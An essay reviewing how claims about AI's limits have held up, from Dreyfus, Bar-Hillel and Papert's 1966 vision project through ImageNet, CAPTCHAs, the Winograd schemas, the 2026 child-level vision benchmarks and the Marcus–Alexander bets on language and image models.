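The best defence of Dreyfus is that he was right about hand-written rules, and that neural networks are the different kind of machine he asked for. Much in the paper supports this. He wrote that progress in the non-formal area would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", whose only prototype was the human brain. He quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who hoped for a computer that worked with patterns and vague similarities and whose individual components did nothing simple or easy to describe. That describes a trained neural network rather well. In Dreyfus's table, people also learn non-formal activities from examples, as neural networks do.

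But in a note on the non-formal area, Dreyfus also wrote that machines able to do what this area covers "could not be digital computers". Neural networks run on digital computers, which store each connection strength as a string of ones and zeros and multiply and add these numbers in definite steps.

Dreyfus had good arguments that nobody could write down the rules for understanding a sentence or recognising a face. He concluded that no digital computer could do these things, but that follows only if a computer can use nothing except what a person has first spelled out. People write the rules for a neural network's arithmetic and training, and none of these rules are about faces or grammar. What the network learns about faces is stored in millions of connection strengths, which no one can read off as a list of features.

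Language models handle Dreyfus's circle of context by turning each word into a list of numbers and then adjusting every list, over many rounds, based on the others. The model works out the meanings of "pen" and "box" together, much as one solves for x and y in Papert's equations, without having to fix either one first.

Dreyfus came close to seeing the gap in his argument. He granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain by solving the equations of its physics and chemistry, so he never held that human abilities were beyond all computation. He dismissed the idea as impractical because nobody knew the equations and even the simplest reaction would take too long to compute. He did not consider a much cruder system that kept only the brain's adjustable connections, although Frank Rosenblatt had demonstrated a small one, the perceptron, in 1958.

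The defence also gives Dreyfus too much credit on the complex formal area, where hand-written rules have worked. Deep Blue won at chess by searching enormous numbers of positions and judging them with rules that people wrote. In 1996 EQP, another program that relied on hand-written search rules, proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. More than sixty years later, nobody has refuted the narrower claim that hand-written rules cannot handle the non-formal area, although researchers now have little reason to try.

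In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues called the paper "very prescient" and thought it could have improved AI research if Dreyfus had been less hostile to the people doing it. They thought he was often right for the right reasons, for example about how much trouble ambiguity would cause, and wrong mainly where he took a point to the extreme and did not expect researchers to find new methods. Their assessment supports the view that he foresaw slow progress, but not his claim that digital computers could never do the things on his list.

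### Later editions and the need for a body

Dreyfus expanded the paper into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). By the time he revised it as *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), neural networks had become popular again. According to Brey, he accepted their basic assumptions, since they learn from experience and do without explicit rules, but he doubted that they would ever generalise well enough to reach human intelligence. Someone who has only eaten apples indoors knows that apples are also edible outdoors, and almost anything a person knows may bear on such a judgement. On this view, a network could generalise like a human only if it were as complex as a human brain and had a body and childhood like a human's.

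Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had already written in *Making a Mind vs. Modeling the Brain* (1988) that if intelligence takes a whole organism in a whole culture, neural networks "still have a very long way to go". They were right that the small networks of the time were inadequate. Brey described networks of a few dozen to some thousands of units, whereas large language models have many billions of connections. But these models easily answer the question about apples without having a body or a childhood. However, they learned from text by people who had both, so their success does not show that a machine could succeed without anybody's bodily experience.

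The 1965 paper mentioned the body only in a footnote, as a possible objection that Dreyfus chose not to defend there. In his 1972 book he gave the body a chapter, drawing on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. He accepted that an artificial agent with a body was possible in principle, so this claim too applied only to one kind of machine.

Brey found the claim unclear and separated two versions. The first, that intelligence is spread through the body, is implausible for abstract thought, because people who are paralysed or lose limbs can still reason. The second, that intelligence needs a body in order to develop, is more plausible. Children's first words are about things they see and handle, and they first use numbers to count objects. Abstract reasoning may grow out of these skills.

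Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, reject both versions. They define grounding as a consistent link between symbols and something outside the symbols, and embodiment as presence in physical space. They count an agent as intelligent if it has motivation, predicts, understands causes and learns from experience. They argue that prediction does not need grounding, since language models learn it from the statistics of text, but that the other three do. Motivation requires a standard of better and worse that comes from outside the agent's symbols, and an agent learns causes by acting and seeing what changes. But the surroundings it acts in can be digital. Programs that became superhuman at chess and go, for example, learned by trial and error in a world consisting only of a board and its rules.

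Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that the argument depends heavily on how intelligence is defined. If it is mastery of one's own environment, whatever that environment is, then an agent living on the internet needs no body almost by definition. In their main thought experiment, such an agent earns money online, but a cooperative human proves the agent's identity to websites and transfers the money. Dreyfus's list provides better evidence, because programs without bodies have now done every item on it, so none of those abilities needs a body at the time of use.

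Ma and Narayanan also take up an objection they trace to the 1992 edition, that the physical world holds more information than symbols can convey. They answer with the sampling theorem from signal processing, under which a computer can reproduce a continuous signal exactly from separate measurements taken at more than twice its highest frequency. The theorem shows that digital form is no barrier in itself, but not that anyone has recorded the right signals, such as how a wet cup feels just before it slips. Ma and Narayanan concede that having a body may be the only practical way to learn physical intuition of that kind, although they think enough data and computing could in theory replace the body.

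## What happened to the claims about seeing?

Seymour Papert mocked Dreyfus in 1968 for reading too much into early failures, but in 1966 he had made a bad forecast of his own about seeing. That July he wrote *The Summer Vision Project*, a plan for MIT's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". They would start with programs that divided a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and chaos. By the end of August, other programs would name the objects by matching them against a list, beginning with balls and bricks and moving on to tools, cups and a cigarette packet with writing on it. The plan was for a group coordinated by a student, Gerald Sussman, although in the popular version of the story Minsky gives the whole job to one undergraduate.

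The group did not finish that summer, and for almost fifty years no program could reliably name everyday objects in ordinary photographs. Papert chose the task partly because it seemed to split into parts that people could work on separately, but the parts depended on one another. The edge of a shadow on a table can be as sharp as the edge of a cup, so a program can't divide the picture into objects without some idea of what the objects are, and it can't identify the objects until it has divided the picture. Dreyfus had described the same kind of circular problem in chess.

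### A research team and five years

Programmers were still joking about the summer project in September 2014, when Randall Munroe's web comic *xkcd* ran a strip called "Tasks". A manager wants an app that checks whether the user is taking a photo in a national park, which the programmer can do in a few hours. The manager also wants the app to check whether the photo shows a bird, and the programmer asks for "a research team and five years" to do that. In a note attached to the strip, Munroe recalls Minsky and the undergraduates of the 1960s.

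About a month later, the photo-sharing site Flickr put up a page called *Park or Bird* that did both. Its engineers used a kind of neural network that had been winning image-recognition contests since 2012. Munroe's estimate came too late to be a forecast, but it fairly described work that others had already done. In about 2007, Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, began collecting the pictures that those networks needed, and the breakthrough came five years later.

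Li's collection, ImageNet, grew to about 14 million photographs in some 22,000 categories. The photographs came from the web, and tens of thousands of people, paid small amounts online, checked what each one showed. From 2010 an annual contest used 1,000 of the categories, with 1.2 million photographs for training and others for testing. Programs made five guesses about each test photograph, and it counted as an error if none was right.

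The best programs got 28% of the photographs wrong in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 a network called AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, got 15% wrong, while the runner-up was still at 26%. After that almost everyone switched to neural networks. The winning error rate fell to 12% in 2013, 7% in 2014 and less than 4% in 2015.

### What changed in 2012

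Before AlexNet, researchers designed features by hand. A feature is something a program measures in a picture to identify what the picture shows, such as how many edges run in each direction within a small area. AlexNet learned its features from its training photographs.

A learned feature is a small grid of numbers called a filter. The network lays the filter over a patch of the picture, multiplies each number by the brightness of the point beneath it, and adds up the results. Suppose a filter has three rows, each containing the numbers −1, 0 and 1, and lies over a patch where every row goes from dark (10) through grey (100) to bright (200). The total is

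3 × (−1 × 10 + 0 × 100 + 1 × 200) = 570

On a patch of even brightness, the −1 and the 1 cancel out to give a total of 0. This filter therefore detects vertical edges. The numbers in a filter are connection strengths, so the network learns them in training. AlexNet's first layer learned filters for edges and patches of colour, and later layers combined their results to detect textures and parts of objects.

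The idea was more than twenty years old. Yann LeCun's networks of this type learned to read handwritten digits in 1989 and were soon reading bank cheques, but larger networks needed more examples and more computing power than anyone had. ImageNet supplied the examples, and graphics processors supplied the computing power. These chips, made for video games, do the same simple sum for many points of a picture at once, which is the kind of arithmetic filters need. AlexNet had 60 million connection strengths, and training it took two such chips five or six days.

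Together the two chips could do about three trillion operations a second, roughly a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the whole brain and about the same as his estimate for Deep Blue. The comparison is rough because an operation on a graphics chip is not quite the same as one of Moravec's instructions. Still, the episode supports Moravec, who blamed weak computers for slow progress in vision, more than McCarthy, who put more weight on good programs.

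The common claim that machines became better than humans at recognising objects in 2015 rests on essentially one man's score. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, practised on 500 of the contest's photographs, then labelled another 1,500 and got 5.1% wrong. A second person, who had practised less, got 12% wrong. The 1,000 categories included 120 breeds of dog, which few people can tell apart, so a machine could beat Karpathy without seeing better than he did in daily life.

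Unusual photographs were harder for the networks. In 2019 researchers at MIT and IBM released ObjectNet, a set of pictures of household objects lying on their sides, seen from odd angles or in the wrong room. Networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. By 2021 OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million pictures with captions, named about 72% of the objects correctly. Networks have therefore been reliable on the photographs people usually take since 2015, and on unusual ones since the early 2020s. Everyday use began in 2015, when Google Photos let people search their own pictures for dogs or beaches, and phone apps were naming species of birds well before the five years predicted in the cartoon had passed.

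### What websites bet on human sight

In 2000, programs were opening free Yahoo email accounts in bulk to send junk mail. Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum and others at Carnegie Mellon University designed a test that asked visitors to read a distorted word. They called such tests CAPTCHAs, short for "completely automated public Turing test to tell computers and humans apart". A site that used one relied on people being able to see something that programs could not. Unlike most people who say that machines can't see, the site's owner had something to lose if this was wrong.

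The inventors of the CAPTCHA never said that programs would always fail it. In 2003 they wrote that the test was useful whether or not programs could pass it, because a program that passed would have solved an open problem in AI. A program also needs much less than human skill to defeat a CAPTCHA. It can try thousands of times, so a success rate of 1% is usually enough to make the test worthless, and a good first demonstration refutes the claim that programs cannot pass.

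That demonstration came in 2003, when a program by Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik at Berkeley read 92% of the words in the CAPTCHA Yahoo was using. Designers responded by distorting the words more heavily. In 2005 Microsoft researchers found that programs were already at least as good as people at recognising single distorted letters, so people's remaining advantage was mostly in telling where one letter ended and the next began. Google reported in 2014 that its software could read the hardest words in its CAPTCHA service 99.8% of the time.

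Microsoft had meanwhile made a bet on cats. Its Asirra test of 2007 showed twelve photographs of cats and dogs and asked the visitor to pick out the cats. People passed 99.6% of the time. "Barring a major advance in machine vision", its designers expected programs to have no better than a 1 in 54,000 chance. A year later, Philippe Golle of the Palo Alto Research Center had a program that was right about 82.7% of single photographs. Its chance of getting all twelve right was

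0.827¹² ≈ 0.10

That is more than five thousand times the expected figure, and it was reached without a major advance. The major advance came later. In a public contest that ended in early 2014, the winning neural network classified 98.9% of the photographs correctly, which gives a 0.989¹², or about 88%, chance of getting twelve right in a row. Microsoft closed Asirra that year.

At the end of 2014 Google replaced its distorted words with a box to tick, and asked only visitors it was unsure about to pick out street signs or cars from a set of photographs. In 2018 it introduced a version with no puzzle. In a study published in 2023, researchers at the University of California, Irvine, gave current CAPTCHAs to 1,400 people, who read distorted text correctly between 50% and 84% of the time, far less often than the best programs. A year later a team at ETH Zurich reported a program that solved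 all of Google's photo puzzles. Many sites still use CAPTCHAs, but this is little evidence about human sight, because the tests now depend largely on how the visitor behaves and on making every attempt take a little time or money.

| Older claim | Made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Summer workers will build a program that names the objects in a scene | 1966 | Failed; reliable performance came in 2015 |
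| People can read distorted words and programs cannot | 2000 | Refuted in 2003; reliable performance by 2014 |
| Programs have at most a 1 in 54,000 chance of sorting twelve cats and dogs | 2007 | Refuted in 2008 |
| Recognising a bird in a photo will take a team five years | 2014 | Refuted within about a month |

The optimists' claim was wrong by almost half a century, but the three sceptical claims lasted only three years, one year and one month. Four claims are too few to show a trend. The cartoon was also already out of date when it appeared.

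### Tests that small children pass

In January 2026 two research groups made a new kind of claim about seeing. They said that vision-language models, which can name almost any object in a photograph and answer university-level questions about diagrams, fail at simpler visual tasks that small children can do.

*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested adults and AI models on 388 picture puzzles of 22 types, based on children's textbooks and standard tests of visual development. In one type, the solver follows a line through a tangle to find which bin an apple core goes into. Others involve finding two identical figures among many similar ones, or counting the blocks in a stack when some are hidden. Sixteen adults with university degrees got 94.1% right. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 34.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 14.2%.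 The adults made no mistakes in counting blocks, while no model got much more than a fifth of those questions right.

Twenty children at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, all from one school, took a shorter test of 20 questions that fitted into one 45-minute lesson. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but was about 20 percentage points behind the six-year-olds. That gap is only four questions, so it is enough to say that Gemini does worse than a six-year-old, but not to give it a precise mental age.

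*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 500 multiple-choice questions in ten tasks, including reading clocks, fitting jigsaw pieces, finding shapes hidden among crossing lines and locating the numbers from 1 to 16 in a scrambled grid. Three children, aged six and seven, averaged 95.32 out of 100, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 67.33. The models were weakest at following and searching, where GPT-5 scored 48 and the children about 96. GPT-5 did best on visual memory, with 82. Three children are enough to show that some children can do the tasks, but the average for their age group could be quite different. The models were not the newest even in January, when Chen and colleagues were already testing the successors of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

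The best evidence about children comes from *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, June 2026), which compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Germany and Canada. Two of its six tasks test visual reasoning directly. In mental rotation, participants identify which of two shapes is the original turned round and which is its mirror image. In matrix reasoning, they identify the missing picture in a three-by-three pattern. The other four tasks cover vocabulary, sentences, mathematics and what characters in a story believe or feel.

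The software gave each child harder or easier questions depending on the child's ability, so a simple percentage of correct answers would be misleading. The researchers estimated an ability θ for each child and a difficulty δ for each question instead. In the simplest version of their model, the chance of a correct answer is

P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

A child whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a child one unit above it has a 73% chance. From these estimates, the researchers could work out how the children would have done on every question, including those they never saw, and compare this with the results of the models, which answered all of them.

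GPT-5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every mathematics question in the comparison right. On mental rotation, every model scored close to 50%, the score expected from guessing between two options. The best models also struggled with matrix reasoning. Tan and colleagues found that the children had less trouble rotating flat shapes, while the models had less trouble with solid ones, which suggests that they approach the task differently. The set-up may have held the models back, because the researchers shrank the pictures to 512 by 512 pixels and limited each answer from a commercial model to 2,048 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

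*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether models can infer what a picture implies, beyond what it shows. Its 522 questions about photographs and videos ask, for example, whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why somebody stops running after a bus. Twenty adults answered 93.1% correctly. GPT-6 Astra was the best of 25 models with 53.6%, and Claude Fable 5.1 got 40.8%. Without the pictures, GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6%, so the questions can rarely be answered from their wording alone. Most models did worst on social questions.

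No children took this test, and they might not do well on it. One question requires working out a hidden label on a beaker from the sequence of numbers on the beakers around it. The way questions were selected also raised the adults' score. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and reviewers kept only the 15% that were clear, required more than looking closely and had an answer everyone agreed on. That is reasonable for a fair test, but it removes questions on which people would have disagreed. The reviewers did not select for questions that models had failed, so the result is more informative than one from a collection of trick questions.

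### Are shapes lost when models turn them into words?

A vision-language model usually cuts a picture into small squares. Its image encoder converts each square into a list of numbers, which the language model processes together with the words of the question. Chen and colleagues think the trouble is a "verbalization bottleneck", in which the model converts the picture into a language-like form before it reasons and loses anything hard to describe. For example, words can convey that a red car is on a road, but not the exact curve of an edge.

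Gemini's written reasoning shows it putting visual puzzles into words. One puzzle asks which piece fits a gap in a honeycomb pattern. Gemini described one piece as having a "shoulder" and another as having a narrow "neck", and chose the wrong one. A person would compare the outlines directly. In another puzzle, which involves following a line through a tangle, Gemini wrote directions (down the left side, along the bottom, up to the green bin) and switched to another line at a crossing.

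Wang and colleagues suspect that part of the models' failure on KidVis begins earlier, when the model cuts the picture into squares. This splits a long line into many short pieces, and the model has to work out which ones belong together. They also noticed that models relied on prior knowledge over the picture itself. Shown a cat with five legs, a model would often give the answer that is right for ordinary cats.

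These explanations lead to different predictions, and the evidence for the verbal one is mixed. Chen and colleagues trained a small model on 1,400 similar puzzles, rewarding it for correct answers, which mainly encourages longer and more orderly written reasoning. Its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on following lines and paths fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. This fits the idea that more written reasoning does not help with things that are hard to describe in words.

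Image generators give evidence on the other side. The same researchers adapted 280 of the puzzles so that a model could answer by drawing on the picture, as a child traces a path with a pencil. If words were the only obstacle, drawing should have removed it. The best of the three generators solved 18.3% of the puzzles, and none solved any of the mazes or correctly traced any of the tangled lines. The comparison is not clean, because the generators were different models from the ones that answered in words, but it suggests that something is missing before a model starts to describe anything.

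*VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct test. It gave models the same four puzzles, including mazes and sliding blocks, either as pictures or as diagrams made of typed characters. GPT-5's success rate was often three or four times as high with the typed version, so its difficulty was mostly in seeing the puzzle, not in planning the moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the typed version on one puzzle, worse on another and about the same on the other two. On a puzzle about moving matchsticks to correct an equation, all the models did better with the picture, probably because digits drawn with typed characters come out misshapen.

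Guo and colleagues attributed 53% of 8,573 wrong answers to errors in perception, 41% to failures to infer something the picture did not show, and 5% to faulty logic. The most common mistakes were missing the decisive detail and misidentifying an object or a person's role. A verbal bottleneck might explain some of the missed details, but it does not explain why a model fails to guess a person's motive.

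These models seem to have lost visual detail somewhere between the picture and the answer. "Turned into words" describes this loss only loosely, because an image encoder produces lists of numbers, not words, and these can hold details that no sentence would. Models clearly lose more detail when they reason about a shape in writing, but the drawing results and the squares suggest that some is lost before that stage.

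### How fast the new gaps closed

Both January papers suggested that larger models would not be enough and that progress might need a different design. This method claim looked doubtful six months later. In *Kimi K3*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI describes the model it released in July 2026 and lists new BabyVision scores for five models. Claude Fable 5 got 90.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9% and Kimi K3 85.7%. The best model trailed the adults by 44.4 percentage points in January and by 3.6 in July.

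The July models could write and run short Python programs, which the January models could not. Such programs can enlarge part of a picture, measure an edge or follow a line point by point. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from this, because Moonshot AI gives no BabyVision scores without Python. It does give scores with and without Python for some other visual tests. On ZeroBench, a set of very hard picture questions, Python raised Claude Fable 5's score from 23% to 46%, but on questions about scientific charts it added less than five points.

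Needing a program to follow a line doesn't show that a model can't see it. People trace mazes with a finger and hold a ruler against a drawing, and nobody says that they can't see. The claim was also that these systems fail the puzzles, and a right answer counts against that claim even if the model used a program to get it. A more serious worry is that the puzzles had been public since January, so developers could have trained on them or on similar ones. The high scores may therefore overstate how well the models would do on new puzzles of the same types.

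Kimi K3 also has a fairly conventional design for reading pictures, with an image encoder of 401 million adjustable numbers attached to a language model of 2.8 trillion. What is new is mostly in the language model. It gets 85.7% with the help of Python, so a different way of reasoning about pictures may be useful but was not necessary to reach that score.

| Test | People tested | Human score | Best model when published | Where the gap stood at the latest score |
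|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision (January 2026) | 16 adults; 80 children on a short version | 94.1% (adults) | 49.7% | Almost closed by July 2026, with Python |
| KidVis (January 2026) | 3 children aged 6–7 | 95.3% | 67.3% | Open for models of 2025 |
| LEVANTE-bench, mental rotation (June 2026) | 1,547 children aged 5–12 across all six tasks | Varies with age | About 50%, the same as guessing | Open in June 2026 |
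| Humanity's Sixth Sense (October 2026) | 20 adults | 93.1% | 53.6% | Open in October 2026 |

None of these scores comes from Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest public models in December, so the three gaps marked open may have narrowed since. On KidVis, the gap between models and children halved in fifteen months, from GPT-4o, released in May 2024, which scored 40, to GPT-5, released in August 2025, which scored 67. Wang and colleagues point out that open models did not improve steadily with size, and that one with 30 billion adjustable numbers did worse than one with 8 billion. But the larger model uses only about 3 billion of its numbers at a time, so this is weak evidence that size does not help.

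LEVANTE-bench shows no such sign of progress on mental rotation, where the largest models, like the smallest, scored at chance. A chance score can hide improvement, however, because a model may get better at parts of a task before it gets more answers right.

The models that came close to adults on BabyVision did poorly on Humanity's Sixth Sense. Without tools, Claude Fable 5 scored 34.5% and Kimi K3 scored 25.5%. Guo and colleagues also let models manipulate the pictures, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Tools that enlarge and measure help much more with following a tangled line than with interpreting the behavior of a person who has stopped running for a bus.

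Newer models did better on this test too, though not steadily. GPT-5.6 Sol, available by July, scored 30.0%. Its successor, GPT-6 Sol, scored 31.2%, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 46.6% by October. Over roughly the same months, Anthropic's Opus models went from 23.5% to 44.6%. GPT-6 Astra was still almost 40 percentage points behind the adults, about as far as the best model had been on BabyVision in January.

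## What happened to the claims about common sense?

People were arguing about whether machines could have common sense long before programs could interpret a photograph. The best-known example came in 1960 from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had become the first full-time researcher in machine translation in 1951. He argued that good automatic translation was unattainable, using one sentence from a story about a boy who has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen."

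Bar-Hillel held that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work out what "pen" means in "the box was in the pen". A pen can be something to write with or an enclosure for small children, and a translator into French has to choose, because French has a different word for each. English readers choose the enclosure without noticing that there was a choice. Grammar doesn't help them, because both meanings are nouns. The word "box" doesn't help much either, because in "the pen was in the box" the pen is probably for writing. But readers know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and fountain pens are, and that a thing can't be inside something smaller than itself. Bar-Hillel considered giving the machine an encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, but dismissed the idea as "utterly chimerical", because the facts people know are in a sense infinite in number.

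This is an in-principle claim, so one program that chooses correctly refutes it. The claim still stood in the late 2010s, when free translation websites translated "pen" as a writing instrument. By the end of 2022, language models chose the playpen and gave the sizes as the reason. The sentence is famous, so a model may have learned the answer from its training text, but models can also interpret new sentences built the same way. Bar-Hillel was right that the choice takes knowledge of the world and that nobody could write all of that knowledge down. The sound part of what Dreyfus said about ambiguity makes the same point. Bar-Hillel did not foresee that a program could pick up much of an encyclopedia's contents by learning to predict text.

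### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2011 Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto proposed a test made entirely of ambiguous sentences. He was dissatisfied with the Turing test because programs in contests like the Loebner Prize did well by joking and changing the subject. Those tactics don't work on a question with one right answer. Levesque called his questions Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who had published a pair of such sentences in 1972.

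A schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one word or phrase:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big. What is too big?
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too small. What is too small?

"It" means the trophy in one sentence and the suitcase in the other. A program that always picks the subject of the sentence, or always the nearest noun, gets one question in each pair right and scores 50%, the same as guessing. Levesque also wanted to rule out questions that a program could answer by counting which words occur together. In one of his examples of a bad question, some women stop taking pills because "they" are either pregnant or carcinogenic. A program could answer this from word counts because pills cannot be pregnant.

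At a contest in 2016, the best program got 58% of the questions right. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had not trained for the test, reached about 71% in early 2019. Later that year, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI collected some 44,000 similar questions and used them to train a network that got 90% right on a standard set of the original questions. People get between 92% and 96%. By 2022, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had developed the test with Levesque, considered it beaten, and they wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* with Vid Kocijan and others.

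They did not think that machines had acquired common sense. Levesque had assumed that a program would have to reason about trophies and suitcases to pass, but the successful programs had learned from enormous amounts of text and, in some cases, thousands of practice questions. A large network can find patterns too subtle for the question writers to notice and remove. In 2021 Yanai Elazar of Bar-Ilan University and colleagues gave credit only when a model got both halves of a pair right, and scores fell sharply. That is a good reason to doubt the models of 2019, but a weaker reason to doubt later ones, which can usually solve a newly written schema and explain the answer.

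### Marcus and Davis's lists of mistakes

Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, often works with the psychologist Gary Marcus, his co-author on the 2022 paper. The two informally test each new language model by typing in everyday situations, and they publish what goes wrong.

In January 2020 Marcus tested GPT-2, which continued whatever text a user typed. It gave the total as five when one trophy was added to two on a table, and wrote that a person who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English. Marcus concluded that huge amounts of data and computing had produced only superficial and unreliable knowledge, and that it was time to "consider investing in different approaches". In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Bet*, gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed, along with similar ones of his own in case OpenAI had corrected Marcus's examples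 by hand. GPT-3 got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly one marks.

By then there was another list. In August 2020 Marcus and Davis had published GPT-3's mistakes in MIT Technology Review, under a headline that called the model a "bloviator". Alexander retested six of them:

| Situation | GPT-3 in 2020 | Newer GPT-3 in 2022 | Alexander's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thirsty person finds a little grape juice in the cranberry juice | The person drinks it and dies | The person takes a sip to check the taste | 1 |
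| A dining table is too wide for the doorway | Saw the door in half | Take the legs off the table | 1 |
| A lawyer's suit is stained, but a stylish bathing suit is clean | The lawyer wears the bathing suit to court | The same, with a warning that it is normally inappropriate | ½ |
| Jack already has a top, and a friend wants to buy him one | Repetitive muddle | A remark that Jack will like "a bottom" | 0 |
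| Where are the clothes left at the dry cleaner's? | "I have a lot of clothes" | At the dry cleaner's | 1 |
| Somebody stirs lemonade with a cigarette | The story turns to a cremation company | Ash makes the lemonade bitter | 1 |

GPT-4 got most of the list right in 2023, and current models handle all of these situations easily.

Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. One child is not a human baseline, but the result weakens the argument that such mistakes prove a machine has no model of the world, since nobody would conclude from the child's wrong answers that she had no such model.

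### Marcus's reply

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that a newer model was more likely to get any given example right, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but denied that this addressed the general problem. In his view, language models lack "cognitive models of the world", and more text only makes them better at imitating how people use words. He made a claim about method, predicting that they would stay weak at understanding physical and psychological matters unless somebody combined them with symbolic systems, that is, rule-based programs. He also offered a bet that if OpenAI gave him and Davis free access to GPT-4, they would find plenty of failures within a day.

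Davis had a more technical objection. Alexander had retested only the questions that the old model got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that the new model had started to get wrong. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. It fails about six of twelve questions, and when asked those six again, it gets about three right, so its score on them rises from zero to three although the model hasn't changed. When Davis ran the whole published set on the newer GPT-3, he found a much smaller improvement than Alexander had, and the newer model got some questions wrong that the old one had got right. His objection is sound and makes Alexander's figures for 2022 unreliable, but it can't explain why later models get nearly everything on both lists right.

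Alexander declined the GPT-4 bet because he expected to lose it. He agreed that Marcus and Davis would find mistakes, but doubted that a small system's mistakes show what a larger one will do. GPT-2 had about a billion connection strengths and GPT-3 about a hundred billion. Alexander put the human brain at a hundred trillion, an estimate he called irresponsible. By that estimate, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than a brain and reasoned badly, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and reasoned noticeably better. Marcus had nonetheless concluded that the approach would never work. Alexander gave about even odds that larger networks would develop models of the world without anybody designing them in. He also gave a 66% chance that by 2030 some language model would make few or no embarrassing errors of practical reasoning, perhaps beating a ten-year-old on questions like Marcus's.

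### LeCun's table

In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a more precise claim on Lex Fridman's podcast. If you put an object on a table and push the table, he said, anyone can see that the object will move too. He believed that no text in the world explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it.

Because the claim was that a text-trained model would never succeed, one success refutes it. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the text-only model behind the first version of ChatGPT, answered the question correctly within a year. The podcast was public, so the example might have been in the training text, but the model also answered correctly for other objects and surfaces.

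LeCun was wrong about what text contains. Hardly anybody writes down that things on a table move with it, but people do write about waiters carrying glasses on trays, passengers on moving trains and vases that fall when somebody bumps the shelf. A model that learns to predict such sentences can pick up the rule that connects them. The failure of LeCun's example doesn't refute his broader view that text is a poor source of physical knowledge compared with sight. Video tests of physical understanding provide more direct evidence about that view than any question in words.

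### A fox wearing lipstick

In June 2022 Alexander also made a bet about AI-generated pictures. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw the things a prompt mentioned but often combined them wrongly. Given a prompt for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected a slightly better model to solve most such problems, perhaps within months. A reader called Vitor replied that combining things correctly would require an internal model of the world, and that solving the problem properly might be as hard as solving AI as a whole.

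In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander recalls that they bet $100 on five prompts. Besides the fox, the prompts described a raven with a key in its mouth on a woman's shoulder, a cat in a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail, and a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball. The best image generator of 1 June 2025 would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten was correct in every detail.

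| Date | Image generator | Prompts correct | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 | Professional raters; Alexander had claimed 3 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | The same company's raters |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, confirmed by the agreed judge |

Alexander won the bet, though it took much longer than the few months he first expected. He had claimed victory too early, which is another good reason not to let people score their own predictions. Vitor had bet on the timing, and his claim was wrong.

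In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won his bet but disputed that image generators had mastered combining parts into wholes. He argued that developers could have trained on the bet's prompts, which had been public for three years. Marcus asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. He found half a dozen such failures in less than an hour and predicted that they would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Alexander had also reported a failure, on a harder prompt that asked for a fox with a basketball, a newspaper with a headline, and a raven with a key.

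A single example can remain difficult for machines for years. Marcus had been using one of his favourite prompts, a horse riding an astronaut, since 2022. In June 2025 he reported in *Image generation* that Google's Imagen 4 got it wrong four times out of four. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted a picture by OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which the horse was riding the astronaut, the astronaut was riding a pelican, and the pelican was riding a bicycle.

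### What would refute Marcus?

If failures are evidence that language models have no model of the world, then a lack of failures must be evidence that they have one. Otherwise no performance could refute the claim and, like Lucas's argument from Gödel, it could not be scored. Marcus seems to accept this. He wrote in 2022 that he could retire if language models ever stopped being weak in this way, and his prediction for the end of 2027 can be checked.

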